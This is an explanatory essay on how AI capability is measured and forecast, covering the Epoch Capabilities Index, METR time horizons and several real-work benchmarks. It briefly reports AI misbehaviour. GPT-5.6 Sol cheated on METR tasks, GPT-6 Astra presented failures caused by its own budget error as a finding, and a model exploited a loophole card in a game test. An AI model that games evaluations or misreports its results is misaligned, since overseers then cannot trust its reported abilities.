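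Percentage scores also hide differences between models near 0% and 100%, as they did on ARC-AGI-3. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 would both have scored 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much more capable.

Exam designers deal with this using item response theory, which estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question from the same set of answers. Its simplest version is the Rasch model:

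P(correct) = σ(ability − difficulty), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. Judging how hard a question is requires knowing how able the people who miss it are, and vice versa, so a computer has to estimate both at once by searching for the values that best fit all the answers.

This method can't place a question that nobody has answered correctly, including the unsolved Erdős conjectures. The fit keeps improving as the difficulty assigned to such a question rises, so the answers set a minimum difficulty but no maximum. Estimating how hard these questions are takes outside information, such as how long people need for similar problems.

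### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, predict a model's score on a benchmark as

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, a single number that applies to every benchmark. D is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability a model needs to score 50%. The slope, α, determines how quickly the score rises as capability passes that point. If a benchmark's items are all about equally hard, its slope is steep, because a model that can solve one of them can solve most.

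With a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0, the formula gives these scores:

| Capability | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% | 98% |
| Gain over the previous step (points) | – | 23 | 15 | 7 | 3 |
| Right answers per wrong answer | 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 20 | 55 |

Each step is the same gain in capability and multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by about 2.7. But near the top of a benchmark, each step adds fewer percentage points than the one before, so someone who saw only the scores might think progress had almost stopped.

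The formula assumes that difficulty rises smoothly from item to item. If the last 20% of a test's items were research problems, the score would level off at 80%, and the sigmoid would wrongly predict a further rise. Faulty items, like those in SWE-bench Verified, can also keep scores below 100%.

Ho and colleagues estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. An invented example shows how the method estimates the missing scores. Benchmark A has slope 1 and difficulty 0. Model X scores 73% on A and 27% on a newer benchmark, B. Model Y scores 88% on A and 50% on B. Their scores on A give X a capability of 1 and Y a capability of 2. Y's 50% on B then puts B's difficulty at 2, and X's 27% gives B a slope of 1. If model Z is tested only on B and scores 88%, its estimated capability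 is 4, and its predicted score on A is about 98%.

Real scores never agree this neatly, so the computer looks for the closest fit. It starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. The scale also needs a fixed point, because adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65.

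The best models gained about 0.55 units a year. At that rate, scores would take about 11 years to rise from 5% to 95% on a benchmark with slope 1, and about two years on one with slope 5. How fast a benchmark saturates therefore depends on both how similar its items are and how fast AI improves.

The public version of the index uses the same method with larger numbers. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the top score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra's previous record, which is about four months of progress at that rate. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the new record later that month. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes the two models as the top of the index.

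There is some evidence that the pace has increased. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast on the index since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Ho and colleagues had already found that the general pace nearly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. But when they tested their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely reported one 38% of the time.

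### METR's time horizon

It's hard to know what a model can do from an index score of 174. METR uses a more familiar unit, the time people need for a task. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. When AI agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people, so the time horizon is not how long a model can work on its own, although it is often mistaken for that.

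*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from four files, take a few seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes an hour, and making a trading simulation 30 times faster by rewriting parts of it for graphics chips takes eight hours.

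For the longer tasks, METR mainly used professionals with about five years' experience. They worked with the same tools as the AI agents and got bonuses for succeeding and for being fast. Across all tasks, METR used more than 800 human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person took one hour and another took four, the task counts as two hours long. For 21 tasks, METR's researchers had to estimate the length.

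Each AI model then tried each task about eight times. Kwa and colleagues fitted this curve to its results:

P(success) = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. This is close to the Rasch model, but it uses the logarithm of human time instead of an estimated difficulty. The method can place a task on the scale even if no AI has solved it, because people can be timed doing the task.

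Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the 2025 paper, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Those two figures imply a β of almost exactly 1, which simplifies the formula to

P(success) = h / (h + t)

For a 15-minute task, this gives a success rate of 59 / (59 + 15), or 80%, as it should. The rate falls to 59 / (59 + 240), or 20%, for a four-hour task and to 11% for an eight-hour task. So a model with a one-hour horizon occasionally finishes an eight-hour task but also fails one 15-minute task in five.

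These are averages over tasks, and a model's success rate can vary widely from one task to another. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results across attempts on the rest.

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every 212 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. The 80% horizon was much shorter but doubled at almost the same rate. In January 2026 METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* increased the number of tasks to 228 and compared the trends on the old and new sets:

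| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Growth per year, revised tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

METR didn't rerun the oldest models, so the first row uses the original estimates in both columns. The growth rates are very different, so a forecaster who extrapolates from this table has to decide which period to use. More recent periods are more relevant if the way companies build AI has changed, but they contain fewer models.

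### The limit at 16 hours

To measure a 50% horizon, METR needs tasks that the model solves about half the time. It has too few of these for the best models of 2026. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those, so the other 26 lengths are estimates.

Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, had an estimated horizon of 320 minutes, with a confidence interval already as wide as 170 to 729 minutes. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the revised set of tasks as nearly saturated. Claude Opus 4.6 came out that month, and *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives its horizon as about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by a METR staff member, reports that of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. With only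 five tasks it never solved, a few faulty or unusual ones could move the estimate by hours.

On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. A reading above that limit is good evidence that a model can do most of METR's tasks, but not that its horizon is 20 hours rather than 60.

In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated in more of its attempts than any public model METR had evaluated, and the estimate of its horizon depended heavily on how those attempts were counted. The trade publication R&D World reports a horizon of about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule, and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. Excluding the attempts with cheating gives 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end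 is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

METR's latest update came out on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents new evidence from public models. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR has added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but the models did worse on work that called for judgement. METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, but its staff considered none of the designs useful.

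Longer tasks should raise the 16-hour limit, although they are expensive to build and time. But nobody knows whether the formula still holds for tasks that long. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the relationship between human time and difficulty for AI could become flatter or steeper beyond the range that METR has tested.

### Which tasks, and whose hours

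A time horizon also depends on which tasks METR includes. In the January revision, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. GPT-5's measured horizon rose by 55% and those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed. The measured trend since 2023 became about 20% faster.

The differences between fields are much larger. In a later note for METR, one of the main researchers behind the 2025 paper writes that horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer through its screen are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models see poorly. In some fields, human time may not predict success at all. OpenAI found that the price of a freelance programming job, which should roughly reflect the hours it takes, did not correlate with whether its models could do it, and the METR researcher doesn't know why.

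The hours also depend on who is timed. METR's tasks are self-contained, and the people it timed had never seen the projects before. When METR gave its contractors five real problems from its own code, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. At that ratio, a two-hour task for a contractor might take a maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes. A company that wants to know how much of its experienced employees' work an AI model can do should therefore expect a much shorter horizon than METR's.

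METR's main reply is that the trend matters more than the level. If every horizon were really half as long, AI would reach any given horizon only one doubling time later. Kwa and colleagues calculate that, for a horizon of one working month (167 hours), halving all the horizons would delay the date by about 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years.

The doubling time seems fairly robust. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, since a task that some people fail is probably longer than the successful attempts suggest. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

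This reply works only if the errors are about the same for short and long tasks. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, those tasks would look too short, and recent models' horizons would be too low relative to those of older models. The trend would then be faster than it appears. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR. METR has also estimated the lengths of most long tasks without timing anyone, and errors in those estimates could distort the trend in either direction.

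A stable trend on METR's tasks does not guarantee the same trend elsewhere. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on them, although even the messiest tasks in the study were tidy compared with writing a research paper. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, for research work, the 80% horizons OpenAI and Google measured internally are 33 and 41 times shorter than extrapolations from METR's chart.

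### Whether capability has a natural unit

The two scales give different pictures of the same progress. The ECI rises by a similar number of points each year, which looks like a straight line. The time horizon doubles at regular intervals, which looks like an explosion. Ho and colleagues found that one converts into the other fairly well:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

For GPT-5, with a capability of 2.65, this gives a horizon of about three hours, compared with METR's revised estimate of about three and a half. Every gain of 0.19 units in capability doubles the horizon. Whether AI progress is "linear" or "exponential" therefore depends on the choice of scale and can't be settled from the data.

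Critics can fairly object that capability has no natural unit. Unlike a measurement of distance or temperature, a capability score of 3 means nothing apart from the benchmarks and formula used to produce it. Ho and colleagues concede that it is unclear what such a score means. This also affects forecasts, because a straight trend line on one scale can be a curve on another, and extending the two can give different dates.

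One reply is that the scale still yields testable predictions. If a model gains one unit, its ratio of right to wrong answers should rise by a known factor on every benchmark, including ones it hasn't taken. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula explains 71% of the variation in scores on average. A sudden change of pace would also appear as a bend under any smooth rescaling, so some claims of acceleration aren't arbitrary even without a natural unit.

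Another approach is to measure capability by how long tasks take people, which does have a unit. But the same proportional increase in human time doesn't always make tasks harder for AI by the same amount. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a three-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although METR's chart shows both as tenfold gains.

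When Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time, and rescaled the results, they got almost the same chart as METR's original. So METR's chart may be a good record of how much better models have become at these tasks, even if some of the times on its axis are misleading.

The best argument for using a particular scale in forecasting is that past progress has been regular on it. METR tried linear, hyperbolic and exponential curves for the time horizons of models up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. But this exponential trend can't last all the way to human-level AI. A system that could do every task people can, however long, would have an infinite horizon, so the horizon would have to grow faster than any exponential before then.

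### Why benchmark scores rise together

A single number can summarise a model only because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, in which two underlying factors explain most of the differences between models' scores. The first is close to general capability. Burnham calls the second "Claudiness", because Claude models tend to be good at programming and weaker at vision and mathematics. The ECI leaves out the second factor, so it underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified and overestimated several Claude models on a test that uses images.

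The same tasks also tend to be hard for different models. In METR's data, the average correlation between two models' success rates across tasks was 0.73. This is partly because long tasks are hard for all of them, but a correlation of 0.40 remained after Kwa and colleagues adjusted for how long the tasks take humans. Something other than length also makes tasks hard for AI in general, and nobody has identified it.

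Nobody knows why scores on different benchmarks rise together. Models may have something like general intelligence, which helps with everything. Or the scores may share other causes, just as children's shoe sizes and vocabularies both increase with age. Newer models have had more computing power and better data, and their developers have trained them on programming, mathematics and many other skills at the same time, so their scores would rise together even if no skill helped with any other.

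These explanations lead to different forecasts for tasks that developers haven't trained for. If ability is general, a higher ECI score should mean better performance on those tasks too. If it comes from training on many skills separately, the index could keep rising while untrained skills hardly improve. The index explains 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. But this doesn't show which explanation is right, because developers train heavily for the kind of software work METR tests.

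Comparing models of the same age and training budget would be more informative. If the models that are better at programming are also better at unrelated tasks that no developer has targeted, general ability is the more likely explanation. Work that is hard to grade automatically would suit this test because developers find it harder to train for. Hong gave six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, real work from Epoch AI's staff, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

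## Whether the remaining problems are harder than recent gains suggest

The tasks that AI can't yet do are mostly harder for it than the ones it can. This is true almost by definition, because a list of unsolved tasks gets harder on average each time AI solves one of the easier ones. For example, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which tested AI on the work of Epoch AI's own staff, dropped basic chart-making from its list of tasks once Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. This raised the average difficulty of the list, although the remaining tasks hadn't changed.

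The best models gain about 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At that pace, they would score 50% in one year on a benchmark whose difficulty is 14 points above their present capability, and in ten years on one that is 140 points above it. Forecasters therefore need to know whether many unsolved tasks are as far beyond current models as the second benchmark, or whether AI improves more slowly on them than the index suggests.

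### The argument from checkable tasks

The usual argument for this claim starts with how developers train reasoning models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the kind of reasoning that led to successful attempts more likely. This works well for mathematics and programming because scoring takes almost no human time. If a person spent an hour grading each attempt, grading a million attempts would take about 500 years of full-time work.

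The argument has four premises:

1. The hard tasks that AI has solved had clear goals and cheap checks.
2. AI solved them largely because developers could train on tasks of that kind.
3. Most of the remaining tasks have vague goals, or results that are expensive to check.
4. Training on checkable tasks does little for the others.

If all four are true, past gains make AI look closer to doing the remaining tasks than it is. People often leave out the fourth, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. Skill at problems with known answers may carry over to problems without them, just as a student who has only done exercises with answers at the back of the book may still become a good engineer.

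*The AI Progress Paradox*, an essay from 2023, argued that people discover the full size of some problems only as they make progress on them. Engineers could not find out how driverless cars behave around fire crews or wet concrete, which one car drove into, until the cars were good enough to cover long distances. The essay also argued that every task AI had mastered was one that a new employee could do in their first five minutes on the job, and that none needed repeated drafts. It compared these successes to a tennis player winning four tournaments, which is no reason to expect the player to do well in a cycling race. It predicted that human-level AI was decades away.

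AI agents have since completed software tasks that take people many hours and plenty of revision, so the point about drafts no longer holds. The point about the first five minutes holds up better, because most benchmarks still use tasks that need little knowledge of a particular workplace.

### How well the premises hold up

The first premise fits mathematics and programming, but AI has also done well on tasks that no program can grade. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) dates ChatGPT's breakthrough to when AI could hold a reasonably coherent conversation about almost anything. The official judges at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad marked AI systems' written proofs by the same criteria as the students', according to Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026).

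GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of realistic tasks from many occupations, fits the argument less well. Experts grade the work, and an automated grader cannot yet fully replace them. Even so, GPT-5.2 reached parity with industry experts soon after the benchmark came out, as Epoch AI notes, while AI's economic effects remained modest. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, suggest that this mismatch is likely because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, unlike much real work. If they are right, clear instructions matter more to AI performance than easy grading, and the argument that the remaining problems are harder should rest mainly on how vague their goals are.

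The lack of an exact answer is becoming less of an obstacle to training models on a task. Developers have long trained chat models on people's preferences between two replies. A newer method takes many published papers and extracts a research goal and a grading checklist from each. The model writes plans for reaching the goals, and a frozen copy of the model grades them against the checklists, so no person has to grade each attempt. However, the model could learn to satisfy the checklist without producing a better plan.

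For the third premise, Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, offers a mathematical reason to expect lower reliability on tasks with vague goals. Each task has a ceiling

R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

Here X is the request and Y is the output the person wants. H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y before anyone reads the request, and I(X;Y) is the part of it that the request removes. If a client could want any of four equally likely logo styles, H(Y) is two bits. A brief that rules out two of the styles removes one bit, so the ceiling is 1/2. A question can remove the other bit if the client knows which style they want, but nothing can if they have no settled preference. For a formal proof, where the statement determines whether an answer is correct, the ceiling is 1.

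Majumdar also compares published benchmarks. On most of the writing benchmarks, the top scores cluster well below the maximum, while on mathematics benchmarks where the top scores cluster, they are nearly perfect. This fits the theory, though noisy grading of writing could produce the same pattern. The ceiling also applies to people, because a human designer with the same brief is missing the same bit of information. The theory can therefore explain why nobody gets a perfect score, but not why AI does worse than a professional.

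### Freelance projects

Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes a benchmark that tests AI on 240 freelance projects in 23 fields. The projects took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total and were worth more than $140,000, an average of about 25 hours and $580 each. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

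The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives these rates, along with those from an automated judge that the benchmark's developers built to save money:

| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best at the benchmark's release | 2.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |
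| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | – |

These results suggest that the gap is large but closing quickly. Fable 5 succeeded on 38 of the 240 projects and failed on 202. Less than eight months earlier, the best system had succeeded on only six. On the S-shaped curve that the Epoch Capabilities Index uses, steady progress multiplies the ratio of successes to failures by a constant factor over equal periods. That ratio grew about 7.3-fold between the two results. Another eight months at that pace would bring the success rate to 58%, and eight more would bring it to 91%.

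That extrapolation probably overstates the pace of progress, because the test setup improved along with the models. The three newest models had better agent software and a desktop with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent criticised each piece of work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. But the models tested came out before GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2, so the best rate in December is probably higher than 15.8%.

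Cost is another obstacle. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project. If it had used the full budget every time, each success would have cost about $950, which is more than the average fee, and someone would still have had to find the 38 good results among the 240.

Flaws in AI work are difficult to find because bad work can look good. One client wanted a redesigned bathroom, with realistic pictures made from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator and a crude, misshapen 3D model. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right software to notice this, which AI judges do poorly. A researcher at METR (2026) found moderate problems in an AI-made project based on the video game Slay the Spire months after first scoring it. In the researcher's experience, AI work often looks worse the longer one examines it, whereas first impressions of human work are more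 reliable.

The models' success rates on these projects don't fall as the time a person would need rises. The models still can't transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly, but they finish in minutes some illustration and programming jobs that would take a person hours. METR's time horizons are therefore a poor guide to when AI will be able to do the rest of this work.

### Furniture, office work and cafés

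AI still struggles with some tasks that have clear goals and answers that are easy to check. Epoch AI's staff laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave models the instruction manual, and asked in which step each part first appears. The top models got about 40% right in May 2026, apparently because models see and reason about space less well than they reason about text. Epoch AI had no proper human baseline, but its informal trials suggested that people can do this in well under half an hour. The test is weak evidence about current systems because it used only one piece of furniture and models from that spring.

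In October, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 office tasks from its own work, covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee would get, and one attempt per task (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting an average of 65% of the items on the grading lists. A human employee would have had to redo or revise the work on every task.

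The models did better on programming and data analysis than on open-ended work. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's house style but still produced a cluttered graphic, while the staff designer had made a simple one. Hong repeated the test in November with newer models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met the standard. Of the results from late 2026, these best support the argument because they cover the strongest public models and work with vague goals. But the test was small and took place at one organisation, whose staff set the standard and graded the work.

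When models score 65% on a task, the remaining items may take much longer than the first ones did, because the models may have met the easier items first. But a client who accepts only work that meets every item could also see almost no progress for years and then a great deal in a short time. If a task had ten independent items and a model met each with a probability of 65%, it would meet all ten about 1% of the time. That would rise to about 60% if the probability per item were 95%, and to about 90% if it were 99%.

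Running a business has even vaguer goals. An AI agent owns and operates Andon Café, a real café that Epoch AI considers the most uncompromising test of whether AI can do a whole job. Wiblin's examples of struggling AI managers are single cases without a human comparison, and many new cafés with human owners struggle too. His examples show that AI can attempt such work and does it badly, but not how fast it is improving.

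There is even less evidence about physical work, beyond the missed forecast for laundry-folding robots. In August 2026 Epoch AI thought AI could not yet talk a less skilled technician through repairing a factory machine, a task in which a person does all the handling. Driverless cars are a more encouraging precedent. They were years behind schedule when *The AI Progress Paradox* appeared, but Waymo has since opened paid driverless taxi services in several American cities.

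### Learning from practice

New employees also do poorly at first, then learn. Epoch AI built EBR-bench to test whether AI can do the same. Models repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, a little-known card-based board game, and write notes for themselves as they go. The tested part of the game has 21 objectives and takes an experienced person two to four hours.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (1 July 2026) reports that, in the first results, three leading models played up to 30 times without improving and scored far below an experienced player who had reached 20 objectives. In this game, damage removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. The experienced player lost about 0.6 cards a round, compared with 2.1 for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and 3.5 for random play. Practice didn't reduce the models' losses. A guide containing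 an experienced player's advice added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, though a later, more detailed one helped more. Epoch AI concluded that AI was still fairly limited to the kinds of task in its training.

That conclusion needed revision within three months. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to *Benjamin Ou*, the Epoch AI staff page of a researcher who works on the benchmark. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch AI then banned the card because it let players avoid most of the planning the test was meant to measure. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* now puts the average performance of frontier models above the median of 13 people of varied experience, who earned $30 an hour plus bonuses for high scores.

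A high score could come from playing well at the start, so Epoch AI also calculates a learning score:

learning score = best result after eight practice games − best result without practice

In July the learning scores were zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from practice in one version of the test, and other frontier models gained two or three.

Those gains are real but modest, and the test setup matters about as much. When a conversation gets too long, the software replaces older parts with a summary. Changing when this happens moved GPT-5.5's score by 13 percentage points, or almost three objectives. Models that had 16 practice games instead of eight hardly benefited from the extra games. Epoch AI stopped those runs in September, so it is unclear whether a better learner such as Opus 5.5 would have kept improving. Generality Labs, which audited the benchmark,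 found in July that models left contradictions in their notes and filled the notes with irrelevant anecdotes. Better note-taking may explain part of the later gains.

Slay the Spire, a much better-known game, tests similar skills and requires models to play by clicking on a screen. Within six months, frontier models went from struggling to win at all to winning more than 90% of games at the basic difficulty. Winning is exactly defined, but a large gap remains at the hardest setting, where Mantell and Stewart give win rates of 20% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 17% for Astra, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players. The game may have been in the models' training data, but Astra also won 35% of games at the hardest setting of a sequel released in 2026, where top players win about 95%.

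### Judging research

Choosing which experiment to run next seems to require the kind of judgement that training on checkable tasks wouldn't provide. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested this on eight new, open-ended problems in AI research. A model or a human expert designs an experiment, a fixed coding agent runs it, and the designer interprets the result and plans the next one. They measured how much computing each needed to reach a given score:

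multiplier = computing the expert needs / computing the model needs

A model has a multiplier of two if it matches the best expert attempt on a problem with half the computing. The attempts came from 24 experts in all. Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than the experts, so its multiplier was above one. The multiplier for frontier models has doubled about every three months since December 2025 (95% confidence interval: 1.7 to five months). Before that, it doubled every 14 months.

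This result is strong evidence against the idea that AI lacks judgement in general, but it covers only part of research. Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. They supplied the problems and tested only the last two skills. Each problem also had a score that showed whether an experiment had helped. Only about three experts worked on each problem, so the best of them may not have been among the best in the field.

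AI does worse when there is no score to guide it. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark has 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, and the model has to pick the one in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Researchers agree with the benchmark's answers about 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, reached 60% at its highest effort, which is barely distinguishable from guessing with only 92 pairs.

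In one of Epoch AI's office tasks, a later model, GPT-6 Astra, designed a pilot experiment on other AI models and gave them too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. Hong and colleagues report that it then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An experienced researcher would probably have suspected the budget first.

### More computing time

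If a model could do any task by working on it long enough, the main obstacle to solving the remaining problems would be cost. According to Epoch AI, experiments generally find logarithmic gains at best, meaning that each tenfold increase in computing adds the same number of points. For example, if a model scored 40% at $10 a task and gained ten points with each tenfold increase, reaching 80% would cost $100,000 a task. That is impractical for most work, but a tenfold fall in prices would reduce it to $10,000, and a better model might start from a higher score.

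Extra computation helps most when answers are easy to check. If each attempt at a task has a 5% chance of success, 50 independent attempts with a perfect verifier will produce at least one confirmed solution 92% of the time. Without any way to tell good attempts from bad ones, the model has to submit one at random, and its chance of success is still 5%.

A weak judge falls between these cases. The automated judge for the Remote Labor Index accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.3%, so at most about a third of the projects it accepted met the human standard. But it ranked the models in nearly the same order as the humans did, so it could still help someone choose a model.

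A verifier is not always enough either. Repeated attempts at most of Bloom's unsolved Erdős conjectures failed, although a computer could check every proof. No one knows the best way to use the computing power. Several agents working together may be more efficient than one long line of reasoning, and the best approach may differ between fields. On the freelance projects, using a second agent to criticise the first improved the results, so extra computing can help with work that is hard to grade. The Center for AI Safety has not yet measured how much it can help.

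### Whether training carries over

The fourth premise is the least settled, and there is some evidence against it. AI systems have improved on an Epoch AI benchmark of puzzles from an undisclosed game, although their developers are unlikely to have trained them on that game. On MirrorCode, a software benchmark, they do nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. These findings, along with the later results on EBR-bench, make it hard to maintain that AI can do only what it has practised.

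But all of these tasks have a definite score, so they show that training carries over to unfamiliar tasks, not whether it carries over to tasks that are hard to grade. The results on hard-to-grade work are mixed. Scores rose sixfold on the Remote Labor Index, which consists of work that only people can grade reliably. But models had failures on Epoch AI's open-ended tasks, and METR found in November that they did worse on work that called for judgement.

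None of this evidence isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. Developers spend billions of dollars on new training data, and some of it may resemble freelance projects. If so, scores on the index could have risen without gains in mathematics and programming carrying over to other work. A cleaner experiment would be to train one model further on mathematics and programming alone, then have experts compare its reports and designs from before and after without knowing which were which.

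Epoch AI considers it possible that reinforcement learning has passed a threshold beyond which models improve at everything together. GPT-3 was a similar surprise in 2020. It was trained only to continue text, but it could do many tasks that nobody had trained it for.

### Missing advances or more of the same

People who think basic advances are still missing usually mention continual learning, data efficiency and reliability. A model's parameters stay fixed after training. It can store facts and strategies in notes, but sceptics doubt that notes can replace the gradual learning that makes a person skilled at a job. The July results on EBR-bench supported this doubt. The October results weaken the claim that models can't learn from notes at all, but they show a gain of only a few objectives in a board game, which is far less than a person learns from a year in a profession.

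AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, is a standard example of how much data AI training can require. It began by imitating 971,000 human games, or more than 18 years of continuous play at ten minutes a game, and then played against copies of itself for far longer. Those who expect present methods to suffice can point to ARC-AGI-3, where GPT-6 Astra learned new games in fewer actions than people. ARC Prize uses the number of actions to measure how much experience a system needs. The two results are compatible because training a model takes vastly more data than a person ever sees, but the trained model can then learn some new tasks from very little. Forecasters have to judge whether it can also do so for tasks unlike those in its training.

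The worry about reliability is that small errors add up. If a job has 100 steps and any error ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds on only 37% of jobs. At 99.9%, it succeeds on 90%. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in 2023 that if the economic value of language models disappointed, reliability would be the likely reason. This calculation understates the success rate of agents that notice and fix their mistakes. Astra's 98% win rate at the basic level of Slay the Spire shows that a model can be reliable over a long series of decisions. Majumdar shows that occasional checks by a perfect verifier keep errors from building up, so the worry applies most to work without such checks.

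In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, which he defines narrowly as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He writes that the remaining weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or invented facts.

In 2023, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, speculated that human-level AI could arrive in two or three years, while *The AI Progress Paradox* predicted that it would take decades. If Mollick is right, Amodei's forecast was closer for work on a computer, though still too short. Neither forecast has been tested for physical work or whole jobs.

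Few people on either side have committed themselves to scores. Their positions imply roughly these predictions:

| Measure | If a basic advance is missing | If present methods suffice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remote Labor Index | Levels off well below 50% | Passes 50%, perhaps in 2027 |
| Learning scores on unfamiliar games | Stay small, or rise only on games like those in training | Rise with each generation of models, and with longer practice |
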